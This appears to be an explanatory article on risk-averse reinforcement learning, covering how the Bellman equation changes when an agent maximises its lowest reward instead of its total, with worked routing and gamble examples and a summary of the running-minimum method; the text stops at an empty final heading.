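# Maximising the minimum reward: risk-averse Bellman equations in reinforcement learning

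## What does it mean to maximise the minimum reward?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns how to act by trial and error. Each time the agent acts on its environment, such as a game, a simulated robot or a data network, the environment changes and the agent receives a reward, a number that scores how well that moment went. Because the agent collects many rewards, its designer has to decide what counts as doing well over the whole sequence. Designers usually add up the rewards and average that total over the possible outcomes, but they can instead aim to make the lowest reward in the sequence as high as possible.

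Maximising the minimum reward is attractive because frequent small gains can't make up for a rare large loss, as they can in an average. Suppose an action gains 2 points 999 times in 1,000 and loses 1,000 points the other time. On average it gains 0.998 points, so an agent that maximises the average takes it whenever it can and eventually incurs the loss. Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, warned that the expected value can be "treacherous" as a basis for decisions, and remarked that decision theory offered many other criteria that most reinforcement learning researchers had not yet taken up.

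### States, policies and values

The standard model of such a problem is the Markov decision process. It consists of the environment's possible states, the actions available to the agent, the probability of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward $r(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ (explained below). "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. The model makes the simplifying assumption that what the agent observes reveals the full state of the environment (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*).

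A policy, written $\pi$, is the agent's rule for acting. For each state it gives the action to take, or the probability of taking each one. Run a policy once and the result is a trajectory, the sequence of states, actions and rewards that came up on that run. The return is the sum of the rewards on the trajectory, usually with later rewards discounted:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \dots$$

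The discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 counts as 10 if it comes at once, 9 if it comes a step later, and about 3.5 if it comes after ten steps. Discounting keeps the sum finite when a trajectory never ends, but it also changes what the agent does. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the agent prefers one point now to two points ten steps from now, which count as only about 0.7, while an agent that adds up its rewards undiscounted would wait for the two. For this reason, *Analyzing and Bridging the Gap between Maximizing Total Reward and Discounted Reward* (2024) uses separate symbols for the policy with the best total return and the policy with the best discounted return.

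The value function of a policy, $V^{\pi}(s)$, is the average return the agent can expect if it starts in state $s$ and follows $\pi$ from there. The optimal value function $V^*(s)$ is the highest such average that any policy achieves. Computing it looks hopeless at first, since the number of possible trajectories explodes with their length. The way out goes back to Richard Bellman, who noted in 1957, as van Hasselt, Quan and colleagues (2019), in *General non-linear Bellman equations*, recount, that expected sums of rewards have a recursive form: the value of one state follows from the values of the states that can come next. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the equation for the optimal value in this form (with the letter $\beta$ for the discount factor):

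$$V^*(s) = \max_a \left\{ r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[V^*(s') \mid s,a\right] \right\}$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over random outcomes. The value of a state is the immediate reward for the best action plus the discounted average value of the next state. The best action is the one that maximises the whole expression in the braces, not just the immediate reward. An agent that knows $V^*$ and the transition probabilities never has to plan more than one step ahead, because it can pick the action that attains this maximum at each step.

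### Two routes

For example, a vehicle must choose between two roads that each take four steps, with no chance involved and $\gamma = 0.9$. The fast road gives rewards of 10, 10, 1 and 10 (the third step might be a bad stretch), and the steady road gives 4 at every step.

We can use the Bellman equation to calculate the value of each route backwards from the last step. On the fast route, the last step is worth 10. The step before it is worth $1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 10$, the one before that $10 + 0.9 \times 10 = 19$, and the first $10 + 0.9 \times 19 = 27.1$. On the steady route, the values are 4, 7.6, 10.84, and 13.8 after rounding. An agent that maximises the return takes the fast route, since its return is about twice as large.

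Now score each route by its lowest reward. The fast route gets 1 and the steady route gets 4, so an agent that maximises the minimum takes the steady one. The rewards are the same as before, and so are the roads. Only the rule that turns four numbers into one has changed, from

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 \qquad\text{to}\qquad \min(r_0, r_1, r_2, r_3).$$

The minimum ignores every reward except the lowest. A route with rewards 10, 10, 1, 10 scores the same as one with rewards 1, 1, 1, 1, and it makes no difference when the lowest reward occurs. An extra step can never raise the score. The objective therefore needs rewards that are informative at every step. Suppose a board game gives 0 on every move, then 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss at the end. The lowest reward is 0 after either a win or a draw, so an agent that maximises it will try not to lose but has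 no reason to try to win. A reward such as the distance to the nearest obstacle suits the objective much better, because its lowest value on a trip is the closest the vehicle came to a collision.

The reward hypothesis holds that any goal, which would include maximising the minimum, can be expressed as a sum of rewards. Van Hasselt and colleagues cite it and trace it to a textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto. Nägele, Olle and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives Using Reinforcement Learning*, say that many problems do not fit that form straightforwardly. They construct rewards whose sum equals the minimum, but the agent must keep track of the lowest reward it has received so far. With the original rewards and no such memory, the sum and the minimum are different objectives. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Reward Aggregation*,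 prefer to keep the rewards and change the rule that combines them, partly because redesigning a reward function by hand is notoriously difficult and can produce unwanted behaviour.

### Over time and over chance

The two routes involved no chance. With chance, the same policy can produce different trajectories on different runs, so the designer has to aggregate both over the rewards within a trajectory and over the possible trajectories to get a single number. Either aggregation, or both, can be a minimum.

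| | Add up the rewards over time | Keep the lowest reward over time |
|---|---|---|
| **Average over chance** | Expected return | Expected minimum reward |
| **Take the worst that chance can produce** | Worst-case return | Worst-case minimum reward |

The expected return suits someone who faces the same problem thousands of times and can tolerate an occasional bad result, such as a firm with a large fleet of delivery vans. The expected minimum reward suits a network engineer, because the link with the least bandwidth limits the speed of the whole connection; Nägele and colleagues give network routing as their example of such a problem. The worst-case return suits someone who has to guarantee a total, such as an expedition planner whose supplies must last even on the unluckiest trip. The worst-case minimum reward suits someone who cannot survive a single low reward, such as a pilot whose reward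 is the height above the ground.

Adding two more routes is enough to distinguish all four objectives. A ferry gives a reward of 6 at each of four steps nine days in ten, and 0 at every step one day in ten. A mountain pass gives rewards of 20, 20, 0 and 20 nine days in ten, and 0 at every step one day in ten. With $\gamma = 0.9$ as before, the scores are as follows, with the best in each column in bold.

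| Route | Expected return | Expected minimum | Worst-case return | Worst-case minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 27.1 | 1 | **27.1** | 1 |
| Steady | 13.8 | 4 | 13.8 | **4** |
| Ferry | 18.6 | **5.4** | 0 | 0 |
| Mountain pass | **47.3** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each route is best under exactly one objective. The worst-case scores depend on which outcomes are possible but not on how likely they are. If the ferry failed one day in a million instead of one in ten, its expected minimum would rise to almost 6, but both of its worst-case scores would stay at 0.

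Papers sometimes confuse the first table's columns with its rows. Tang and colleagues, for instance, describe a minimum over time as the worst-case outcome, although it is only the worst step on a given trajectory. The distinction does not matter when nothing is random, because each policy then has only one trajectory and the two rows are the same. With randomness, it determines whether the ferry is the best choice or tied for the worst.

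### Wald's maximin rule

The criterion in the bottom row resembles a rule that Abraham Wald developed in statistics between 1939 and 1950 for decisions under uncertainty when no probabilities are available. Wald's rule judges each option by its worst possible outcome and chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Game theorists picture this as a game in which the decision-maker moves first and Nature, having seen the move, responds with the outcome that is worst for the decision-maker. The resulting payoff is the option's security level.

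Applying Wald's rule to policies, with the return as the payoff, gives the worst-case return criterion. Heger introduced this criterion to reinforcement learning in 1994, with an algorithm that finds the policy with the highest worst-case discounted return. If the payoff is instead the lowest reward, the same rule gives the worst-case minimum reward.

The expected minimum reward does not follow from Wald's rule in this way, because it averages over chance, which requires the probabilities that Wald did without. The two are still similar, because maximin does not require Nature's options to be uncertain events. In the fork example, the options can be the four time steps. The driver commits to a road, Nature picks the step at which to score it, and the driver's best choice against such an opponent is the steady route.

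The minimum can also be taken over something other than time or chance. The Alignment Forum post *minimax as an approach to reduced impact ai* takes it over the candidate utility functions of a designer who doesn't know which one is right, in the hope of getting an AI system whose actions are not bad under any of them. This proposal has the same formula as the objectives in the table but otherwise has little in common with them.

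### In what sense this is risk-averse

Authors often describe agents that maximise a minimum as risk-averse. Tang and colleagues use the term for an agent that crosses a three-by-four grid, where each step brings a small negative reward that varies by cell and the goal brings a positive one. The term needs some care when an agent maximises the expected minimum.

Risk aversion in reinforcement learning normally concerns the return as a whole. *Reinforcement Learning Methods for Risk Averse Sequential Decision Making* (Delage, 2025), for example, considers the risk in the discounted sum of rewards along a trajectory. An agent that is averse to this kind of risk gives up some average return to avoid trajectories with a low total. (Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* uses the term in a related sense, for an AI system that gains less additional utility from each further share of resources.) Maximising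 the expected minimum reward instead guards against low rewards at individual steps within a trajectory.

We can see how the two differ by comparing the steady route with two coin-toss gambles that also give an average reward of 4 per step. In the first gamble, one toss at the start decides whether the route gives 8 at all four steps or 0 at all four. In the second, a new toss at each step decides whether that step gives 8 or 0.

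| Route | Expected return | Expected minimum | Chance that the return is zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 at every step | 13.8 | 4 | none |
| One toss for the whole route | 13.8 | 4 | 1 in 2 |
| A fresh toss at each step | 13.8 | 0.5 | 1 in 16 |

An agent that maximises the expected minimum is indifferent between the steady route and the single toss, even though the toss leaves it with nothing half the time. It avoids the fresh tosses because four of them include at least one 0 with probability 15/16. Someone worried about a low total would prefer the fresh tosses to the single toss, since good and bad steps partly cancel when each has its own toss.

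The same thing happens with the action that gains 2 points 999 times in 1,000 and otherwise loses 1,000. If the action comes in the middle of a trajectory whose other rewards are all 0, the gain cannot raise the minimum above 0, but the loss lowers it to −1,000. Taking the action therefore gives an expected minimum of −1, while declining it gives 0. The agent declines, which is the caution that people hope for from this objective. But if the action makes up the entire trajectory, the lowest reward is the only reward. Its average is 0.998, which is more than the 0 from declining, so the agent accepts the gamble as an ordinary agent would. To decline here, it would also need some caution about chance.

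## How does the Bellman equation change when the sum becomes a minimum?

In an environment without randomness, the plus sign in the Bellman equation becomes a minimum, and little else changes. The ordinary equation works because the sum of a sequence is its first term plus the sum of the rest. A minimum splits in the same way:

$$\min(r_0, r_1, r_2, \dots) = \min\big(r_0,\ \min(r_1, r_2, \dots)\big)$$

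To find the lowest of a hundred rewards, it is enough to know the first one and the lowest of the other ninety-nine.

### Deriving the equation

Suppose an agent in state $s$ follows a fixed policy $\pi$. Its first action brings the reward $r(s,\pi(s))$ and leads to state $s'$, and $V^{\pi}(s')$ is the lowest reward it will receive from there on. The lowest reward on the whole trajectory is therefore

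$$V^{\pi}(s) = \min\big(r(s,\pi(s)),\ V^{\pi}(s')\big).$$

An agent that is looking for the best policy can choose the first action and everything after it. Take any first action, with reward $r$. The possible continuations from $s'$ have different lowest rewards, and a continuation whose lowest reward is $x$ gives the whole trajectory a score of $\min(r,x)$. Raising $x$ never lowers this score, so the agent can't do better than the continuation with the highest $x$, whatever $r$ was. That highest $x$ is $V^*(s')$, which leaves only the first action to choose:

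$$V^*(s) = \max_a \min\big(r(s,a),\ V^*(s')\big)$$

Here is the new equation next to the additive one. When each action leads to exactly one state, neither equation needs an average over next states.

| | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a state | $\max_a\,[\,r(s,a) + \gamma V^*(s')\,]$ | $\max_a \min(r(s,a), V^*(s'))$ |
| What the value measures | A discounted total | A single reward, the lowest on the best route |
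| Value at the end of a trajectory | 0 | $\infty$ |
| Effect of a small rise in $V^*(s')$ on the score of an action | The score rises by $\gamma$ times as much | The score rises by the same amount if $V^*(s')$ is below $r$, and otherwise stays put |

The $\infty$ in the third row plays the same role as the 0 beside it, because including $\infty$ in a minimum leaves the minimum unchanged, just as adding 0 to a sum leaves the sum unchanged. A programmer who adapts code written for sums has to replace the 0 with $\infty$. If the 0 stays and all the rewards are positive, every trajectory that ends has a minimum of 0, so the agent has no reason to prefer one of these trajectories to another.

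The last row matters more for the theory. In the additive equation, an error in the value of the next state shrinks by the factor $\gamma$ when passed back to the current state. The minimum either removes the error or passes it back at full size, which is why the equation can have more than one solution when the agent can loop.

### A graph with four edges

Suppose an agent starts at S and has to reach G through either A or B. The edge from S to A gives a reward of 6, and the edge from A to G gives 2. The edge from S to B gives 3, and the edge from B to G gives 4. Working backwards from G without discounting, we get the following values.

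| | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| At G | 0 | $\infty$ |
| At A | $2 + 0 = 2$ | $\min(2, \infty) = 2$ |
| At B | $4 + 0 = 4$ | $\min(4, \infty) = 4$ |
| At S, going through A | $6 + 2 = \mathbf{8}$ | $\min(6, 2) = 2$ |
| At S, going through B | $3 + 4 = 7$ | $\min(3, 4) = \mathbf{3}$ |

The two equations give the same values at A and B, but they lead to different choices at S. The route through A has the higher sum because the 6 more than makes up for the 2 that follows. The route through B has the higher minimum, and would even if the 6 were 600, because the route through A would still contain a 2.

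If we add a state R whose only edge leads to S and gives a reward of 1, both routes from R score 1, because later rewards cannot raise the minimum above 1. Going through A is therefore optimal for an agent that starts at R, although it is a mistake for one that starts at S.

This departs from the principle of optimality that Bellman stated in 1957, which Rosas, Hyland and Polani (2026) quote in *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* as the usual starting point for such equations. Under that principle, the decisions after the first must be optimal for the state the first one led to. A bad decision at S would lower the sum from R as well, but it may leave the minimum from R unchanged if an earlier reward is low enough. The equation still gives the right values, and the policy that takes the best action at S is optimal from R too, though it isn't the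 only optimal policy.

### Bottleneck routing

Network engineers face an everyday version of this problem when they look for the route whose slowest link, the bottleneck, is as fast as possible. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Cumulative Objective* (Cui and Yu, 2023) includes an example with ten links in which adding up the link rates gives the wrong route. Data travels from a source to a destination through some of four routers, numbered 1 to 4 here, and the reward for using a link is the rate it can carry. The best values from each point are as follows.

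| From | Highest sum of link rates | Highest bottleneck rate |
|---|---|---|
| Router 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Router 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Router 2 | 17 | 5 |
| Router 1 | 24 | 5 |
| Source | 30 | 5 |

The two methods give different routes from router 2. That router has a direct link to router 4 with a rate of 5, but data can also go through router 3, over links with rates of 8 and 4. The detour adds 12 to the sum and the direct link adds 5, so the additive agent takes the detour. Its route has link rates of 6, 7, 8, 4 and 5 and can carry a flow of 4. The route that maximises the minimum has rates of 6, 7, 5 and 5 and can carry a flow of 5, the most that any single route in this network can carry. When rewards are positive, crossing an extra link always increases the sum, even though it doesn't make data travel faster.

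The method in *Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Routing and Spectrum Access in Physical Layer* (2020) waits until a route is complete and then scores each choice by the weakest link from that point on. An alternative is to keep the sum and give a reward of 0 for every link except the last, which receives the lowest rate on the whole route. These rewards add up to the bottleneck rate, but the paper rejects them on the grounds that the agent cannot interpret them during training. The reward for the last link depends on links that the agent chose many steps earlier.

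Scoring every choice by the rate of the whole route also causes a problem. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-flow Routing in Heterogeneous Wireless Networks* (2025) explains that the earlier links can dominate that rate. If the first link has a rate of 1, every later choice scores at most 1, however good it was. This is the same problem as in state R, and the term $V^*(s')$ in the minimum equation avoids it by counting only the rewards after $s'$.

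### Which aggregates have a Bellman equation?

The minimum has a Bellman equation because a computer can work it out one reward at a time. Tang and colleagues turn this observation into a general condition. An aggregate of rewards qualifies if it has three parts:

- a starting value, for a sequence with no rewards in it
- an update rule, written $\triangleright$, that combines one reward with the result for all the rewards after it
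- a final step that turns the result into a single score.

For a fixed policy in a deterministic environment, the result $\tau^{\pi}(s)$ from each state then satisfies

$$\tau^{\pi}(s) = r(s,\pi(s)) \triangleright \tau^{\pi}(s').$$

The discounted sum starts at 0 and updates by $r + \gamma\tau$, while the minimum starts at $\infty$ and updates by $\min(r,\tau)$. Neither needs a final step, but other aggregates do because their recursion has to carry more than one number.

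| Aggregate | What the recursion carries | Final step |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | The highest reward | None |
| Range | The highest and the lowest reward | Subtract the lowest from the highest |
| Mean | The number of rewards and their sum | Divide the sum by the number |
| Variance | The number of rewards, their sum and the sum of their squares | Mean square minus the square of the mean |
| $k$-th highest reward | The $k$ highest rewards | Take the lowest of them |

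The median does not qualify, because the median of the later rewards is not enough to work out the median of all the rewards. For example, the sequences 0, 5, 10 and 5, 5, 5 both have a median of 5, but with a reward of 0 added at the start, their medians are 2.5 and 5. Tang and colleagues note that no summary of fixed size solves this exactly, and that the same is true of the semivariance, which measures variation on one side of the average.

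Having an equation for a fixed policy does not guarantee one for the best policy. Suppose we compare policies by their mean reward, and an agent can finish with either one reward of 5 or three rewards of 4. From that point, the single 5 gives the higher mean. But if we start one step earlier, when the agent receives a 0, finishing with the 5 gives a mean of 2.5, while finishing with the three 4s gives 3. The best choice therefore depends on the state from which we start measuring. Tang and colleagues define an optimal policy as one that is at least as good as every other policy from every state. No policy meets that definition here, so there is no optimal policy for their equation to describe.

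Cui and Yu give conditions that rule out this problem for aggregates that carry a single number. They write $g(a,b)$ for the rule that combines a reward $a$ with the value $b$ of what follows, and require that for all $a$, $b$ and $c$

$$|g(a,b) - g(a,c)| \le |b-c| \qquad\text{and}\qquad b \ge c \ \text{ implies }\ g(a,b) \ge g(a,c).$$

Under the first condition, combining two different values with the same reward never moves them further apart. Together with a discount factor below 1, this makes repeated updates converge to a single solution from any starting guess. Under the second, a better continuation never makes the combined value worse. Cui and Yu prove that if both conditions hold and the environment is deterministic, choosing the action with the highest resulting value at each step gives an optimal policy. The minimum and the maximum both meet these conditions.

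Cui and Yu also give the harmonic mean as an example, for positive rewards and a fixed number of steps. It gives the average speed over a trip from the speeds on stretches of equal length. They acknowledge that this objective reduces to a sum, since maximising the harmonic mean is the same as minimising the sum of $1/r$.

Rosas and colleagues start from a more general problem and arrive at three requirements. The next state may depend on the past only through a summary that the agent can keep up to date, the return must break down step by step, and the way of aggregating over random outcomes must be compatible with both. The third requirement causes difficulty for the expected minimum but is trivial when there is no randomness.

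Their theorem on optimal values also requires that a strictly better continuation always give a strictly better total, and the minimum fails this condition even then. After a reward of 1, for example, continuations worth 2 and 3 both give a total of 1. The equation for the minimum still holds, because the derivation at the start of this section needs only Cui and Yu's weaker condition. But Bellman's principle in its strict form does not hold for the minimum, as the plans from R showed.

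### From the highest reward to the lowest

Some early work in reinforcement learning concerned the highest reward on a trajectory, for which Quah and Quek proposed a value function in 2006. Tang and colleagues say that this method lacked a rigorous justification and took the average and the maximum in the wrong order, so that in random environments it maximised a different quantity.

Gottipati, Pathak and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Reward Formulation in Reinforcement Learning*, took up the same objective for drug discovery, where a chemist wants the single best molecule that the agent comes across and doesn't care about the others. Their equation has a maximum where the additive one has a plus sign:

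$$V^*(s) = \max_a \max\big(r(s,a),\ \gamma V^*(s')\big)$$

The first test used a deterministic grid of 3 by 12 squares, some containing gold mines. An agent that moves along the bottom row collects 27.5 in total, with no single reward above 6. An agent that takes the top row collects only 26.8 but ends on a mine worth 9. Over ten runs of each method, the agent trained on the sum always ended up taking the bottom row, and the agent trained on the maximum always took the top row. An agent that maximises the minimum would be indifferent between the two routes, because the lowest reward on both is −1, for the first move.

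Gottipati and colleagues derive an equation that takes the average after the maximum, but they prove convergence for an update that takes the average first. The two agree in a deterministic environment but can differ in a random one. The test grid has no randomness, so the difference doesn't affect it.

An agent that maximises its lowest reward is minimising its highest cost, where a cost is a reward with its sign reversed. Maximising the highest reward is a different objective, not the same one with the sign reversed, because an agent pursuing it will accept any number of low rewards to reach a single high one.

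Van Hasselt and colleagues had already given a general form of the equation in 2019, $v(s) = \mathbb{E}[f(r, v(s'))]$, in which $f$ can be any function of the reward and the next value. The minimum fits this form, although they were mainly interested in other ways of discounting. In their approach the equation defines the value, so a designer who picks a new $f$ still has to work out what the agent is maximising. Tang and colleagues instead decide first how to aggregate the rewards and then derive the equation.

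It isn't clear who first proposed the expected minimum reward as a safety objective. By 2019, researchers with a background in control theory were using a recursion on the minimum to learn safe controllers. Tang and colleagues cite work from 2020 for the use of the minimum in safety-critical settings such as self-driving. Cui and Yu present the minimum mainly as a tool for communication networks.

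### Could different rewards do the same job under a sum?

According to the reward hypothesis, a designer should be able to keep the ordinary Bellman equation and get the same behaviour by changing the rewards. Whether this works depends on how much of the behaviour the new rewards have to reproduce.

A designer can easily make an additive agent copy the best policy under the minimum in one known environment. In the graph with four edges, a reward of −1 for going from S to A and 0 for everything else sends the additive agent through B. The same method works in any deterministic environment if the designer gives 0 for each action that the best policy under the minimum would take and −1 for every other action. But the designer has to know that policy before writing the rewards, and may have to write new ones when the environment changes.

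Rewards that depend only on the present state and action cannot reproduce how the minimum ranks all the routes. Suppose a route has two links, the first worth 3 or 6 and the second worth 2 or 4.

| First link | Second link | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 |

The first two routes are equally good and share a second link, so their sums are equal only if their first links have the same replacement reward. But then the last two routes, which also share a second link, would have equal sums too, even though one has a higher minimum. No choice of rewards or discount factor avoids this. Steep penalties for low rewards can bring an additive agent's choices close to those of the minimum, but they cannot reproduce this ranking.

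Letting the discount factor depend on the first link works for the four routes above, but it fails if we add a possible second link worth 5. After a first link worth 3, second links worth 4 and 5 are equally good, so they must have the same replacement reward. (The only alternative is a discount factor of 0, which would make the link worth 2 just as good.) After a first link worth 6, however, the 5 is better than the 4, so their replacement rewards must differ.

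The remaining option is to let the reward depend on what has already happened, as in the construction by Nägele and colleagues. They pay the agent the change in the aggregate at each step. For the minimum, the first reward stays the same, and each later one becomes

$$r'_t = \min(r_0, \dots, r_t) - \min(r_0, \dots, r_{t-1}).$$

In the graph with four edges, the route through A then gives 6 and −4, which add up to 2, and the route through B gives 3 and 0, which add up to 3. Each sum equals the minimum of the route's original rewards, and this holds for any route. However, the reward for the edge from A to G now depends on the lowest reward the agent has received so far. It is −4 if that lowest reward is 6, and 0 if it is 1, so the agent has to remember its lowest reward. In a deterministic environment the agent can do without this memory, because the minimum equation already gives it the best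 route from every state, but it needs the memory when the outcomes of its actions are random.

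## What happens when outcomes are random?

When outcomes are random, the minimum equation no longer gives the expected minimum reward. It takes the smaller of the present reward and the value of the next state, which is now an average over possible futures. The minimum of an average is usually higher than the average of the minimums, so the equation usually overestimates the expected minimum reward.

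### Averaging too early

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 3, then 5, and then either 0 or 10 with equal probability. Its lowest reward is 0 if the last reward is 0, and 3 if the last reward is 10, so the expected minimum is 1.5.

There are two obvious ways to extend the minimum equation to random next states. The average-first rule averages the values of the next states and then takes the minimum:

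$$V(s) = \min\big(r,\ \mathbb{E}[V(s')]\big)$$

The minimum-first rule compares the reward with each possible next state and then averages the results:

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\min(r,\ V(s'))\big]$$

Working backwards from the last step, neither rule gives 1.5 at the start.

| | At the state with reward 5 | At the state with reward 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average-first rule | $\min(5, 5) = 5$ | $\min(3, 5) = 3$ |
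| Minimum-first rule | $(0 + 5)/2 = 2.5$ | $\min(3, 2.5) = 2.5$ |
| True expected minimum | $(0 + 5)/2 = 2.5$ | $(0 + 3)/2 = 1.5$ |
| Worst case | 0 | 0 |

The average-first rule gives 3, the same value it would give if the last reward were certain to be 5, so the possible 0 has no effect. The minimum-first rule is right one step before the coin toss but wrong two steps before it. One step before, its value of 2.5 is the average of two possible minimums, 0 and 5. The earlier reward of 3 should lower the 5 to 3 and leave the 0 unchanged. But the rule compares 3 only with the average, which is already smaller, so the value stays at 2.5.

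Jensen's inequality, a standard result about averages, explains why both rules err on the high side. As $x$ grows, $\min(r,x)$ rises in step with $x$ until it reaches $r$ and then stays flat. A function that bends downwards like this is concave, and for a concave function the average of the results is never more than the result for the average:

$$\mathbb{E}[\min(r, X)] \ \le\ \min(r, \mathbb{E}[X])$$

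In other words, a good outcome above $r$ counts only as $r$, so it can't fully make up for a bad outcome below $r$. Averaging first lets it do so. If $M'$ is the lowest reward after the present step, the true value and the two rules line up as follows:

$$\mathbb{E}[\min(r, M')] \ \le\ \mathbb{E}\big[\min(r,\ \mathbb{E}[M' \mid s'])\big] \ \le\ \min(r,\ \mathbb{E}[M'])$$

The minimum-first rule replaces $M'$ with its average for each next state, and the average-first rule replaces it with a single overall average. At the next step back, each rule starts from a value that may already be too high. Because a minimum never falls when one of its terms rises, errors in different steps cannot cancel.

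The rules are exact when all the possible later minimums lie on the same side of $r$. This happens, for example, if the reward is 0 for a failure and 1 for anything else. The expected minimum is then the probability that the agent never fails. With graded rewards, such as the distance to an obstacle, the possible later minimums can easily fall on both sides of $r$.

Because of these errors, Cui and Yu's guarantee from the previous section covers only deterministic environments. For a safety objective, overestimates are worse than underestimates because they make dangerous states look acceptable.

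### Why the best action depends on the past

The best action can depend on rewards the agent has already received, so better arithmetic alone doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the last decision is between a sure reward of 2 and a gamble with equal chances of 1 and 4. The running minimum, the lowest reward so far in the episode, determines which is better.

If the running minimum is 5, the sure option gives a final minimum of 2. The gamble gives 1 or 4, which average 2.5, so the gamble is better. If the running minimum is 2, the sure option still gives 2, but winning the gamble now counts as 2 instead of 4. The gamble gives 1 or 2, which average 1.5, so the sure option is better. The switch comes at a running minimum of 3. (At 1 or below, the options are equally good, since neither can change the minimum.)

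The state of the environment is the same in all these cases, so an ordinary policy, which depends only on the state, must act the same way in each. If the earlier reward was equally likely to be 5 or 2, the agent loses a quarter of a point as a result.

| Policy | Running minimum 5 | Running minimum 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the sure 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Always gamble | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
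| Gamble only if the running minimum is 5 | 2.5 | 2 | 2.25 |

Choosing between the options at random doesn't help either, because any mixture of the first two policies also averages 2. So even a perfect learning algorithm would not achieve the best possible result here if the agent could not remember its lowest reward.

A deterministic plan has a single lowest reward, but a random plan has a range of possible ones. How much of that range still counts depends on the running minimum. A low running minimum limits how much the agent can gain from a gamble without limiting how much it can lose.

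### Adding the running minimum to the state

Nägele and colleagues solve the problem by adding the running minimum $m$ to the state, so that the agent observes everything that determines the rewards described in the previous section. The procedure has three steps.

1. After the first reward $r_0$, pay the agent $r_0$ and set $m = r_0$.
2. After each later reward $r$, pay the agent $\min(r - m, 0)$. This is 0 if $r$ is at least $m$. Otherwise it is a negative number, the amount by which the minimum has just dropped.
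3. Replace $m$ by $\min(m, r)$ and show the agent the new state together with the new $m$.

In the example with rewards 3, 5 and then 0 or 10, the agent's first two adjusted rewards are 3 and 0. The last is −3 if the original reward is 0, and 0 if the original reward is 10. The adjusted rewards therefore total 0 or 3, the two possible minimums, and the average of these totals is the correct 1.5.

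Because the payments add up, the ordinary Bellman equation applies again, with a plus sign and a value of 0 at the end of the trajectory. After the first reward it reads

$$V^*(s,m) = \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[\min(r - m,\ 0) + V^*(s',\ \min(m,r))\big].$$

Here $V^*(s,m)$ is the expected further change in the running minimum if the agent acts as well as possible, so it is never positive. For example, it is −1.5 at the state with reward 5 when the running minimum is 3.

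Nägele and colleagues prove that, for any policy, the expected sum of the modified rewards equals the expected minimum of the original rewards. A programmer can therefore keep an existing learning algorithm unchanged and add a layer of code between it and the environment. Any proof that the algorithm finds the best policy for a sum also applies to the minimum.

Tracking the running minimum takes little extra memory. The running minimum is one of the rewards the environment can give, so with 100 states and 10 different rewards, a table of values needs at most 1,000 entries instead of 100. A neural network needs one more input. The same construction works for any function of the rewards if the agent keeps the full list of past rewards, which grows at every step. Nägele and colleagues show that a small fixed set of numbers is enough for many functions, including the maximum, the product and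 the mean.

### How much the memory gains

Nägele and colleagues use a two-step problem to show that the memory matters. At the first step, the agent has no choice and receives 1 or −1 with equal chance. At the second, it can take a sure 0 or a gamble that gives 1 nine times in ten and −2 otherwise. The best policy gambles after a 1 and takes the sure 0 after a −1, which gives an expected minimum of −0.15. They report that Cui and Yu's method, which doesn't track the running minimum, always takes the sure 0 and gets an expected minimum of −0.5.

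Most of this gap comes from the value assigned to the end of a trajectory, not from memory. For the older method, Nägele and colleagues report values of 0 for the sure option and −0.2 for the gamble. The minimum-first rule gives exactly these numbers if the end value is 0, but a minimum needs an end value of $\infty$, as the previous section explained. With $\infty$, the gamble is worth 0.7 and the older method always gambles, which gives an expected minimum of −0.2, the best possible without memory. Memory therefore adds 0.05 in this example, and the end value accounts for the other 0.30.

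The other direct test of the minimum used square grids of width 3, 4 and 5 with a random reward between −1 and 1 on each tile. For each size, Nägele and colleagues drew ten grids and trained five agents per method on each. Agents with the running minimum learned about as fast as agents with Cui and Yu's update and reached a slightly better final result on average. These grids had no randomness once drawn, so the best policy needed no memory, and the small advantage must come from how the neural networks learned. Nägele and colleagues suspect that errors in the learned values do less harm under their method.

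A simulated lunar lander is a more relevant test because random wind pushes the craft around. The agent maximised its usual total reward minus a penalty for its highest speed during the flight. Subtracting this penalty is the same as adding the minimum of a reward that falls as speed rises. Nägele and colleagues varied the size of the penalty and trained five agents at each setting. They compared these with agents penalised for the square of their speed at every step. The agents penalised for their highest speed consistently achieved a better trade-off between total reward and top speed.

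The remaining experiments concern other functions of the rewards, and their results vary.

- *Investment.* Agents traded 11 stock-market sectors using data from 2006 to 2021. The goal was a high Sharpe ratio, the mean gain divided by its standard deviation. On the years used for training, agents that maximised the exact ratio reached 13.33, against 10.51 for agents that used a standard approximation. On later test years the scores were 0.51 and 0.53, so the advantage disappeared.
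- *Simplifying diagrams of quantum processes.* Agents scored by the best diagram they found along the way learned to reach the best performance in about half as many training steps as agents scored by the sum.
- *Quantum error correction.* On five tasks of preparing a quantum state, the new objective improved a combined measure of speed and final performance by between 3% and 62% on average. On five tasks of finding new codes, it made almost no difference.

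Nägele and colleagues also saw slow early learning on such search problems when trajectories lasted many hundreds of steps. They suggest this happened because the training reward was zero at almost every step. Training rewards for maximising a minimum have the same weakness, since they are zero at every step that does not lower the minimum.

### The same problem with the maximum

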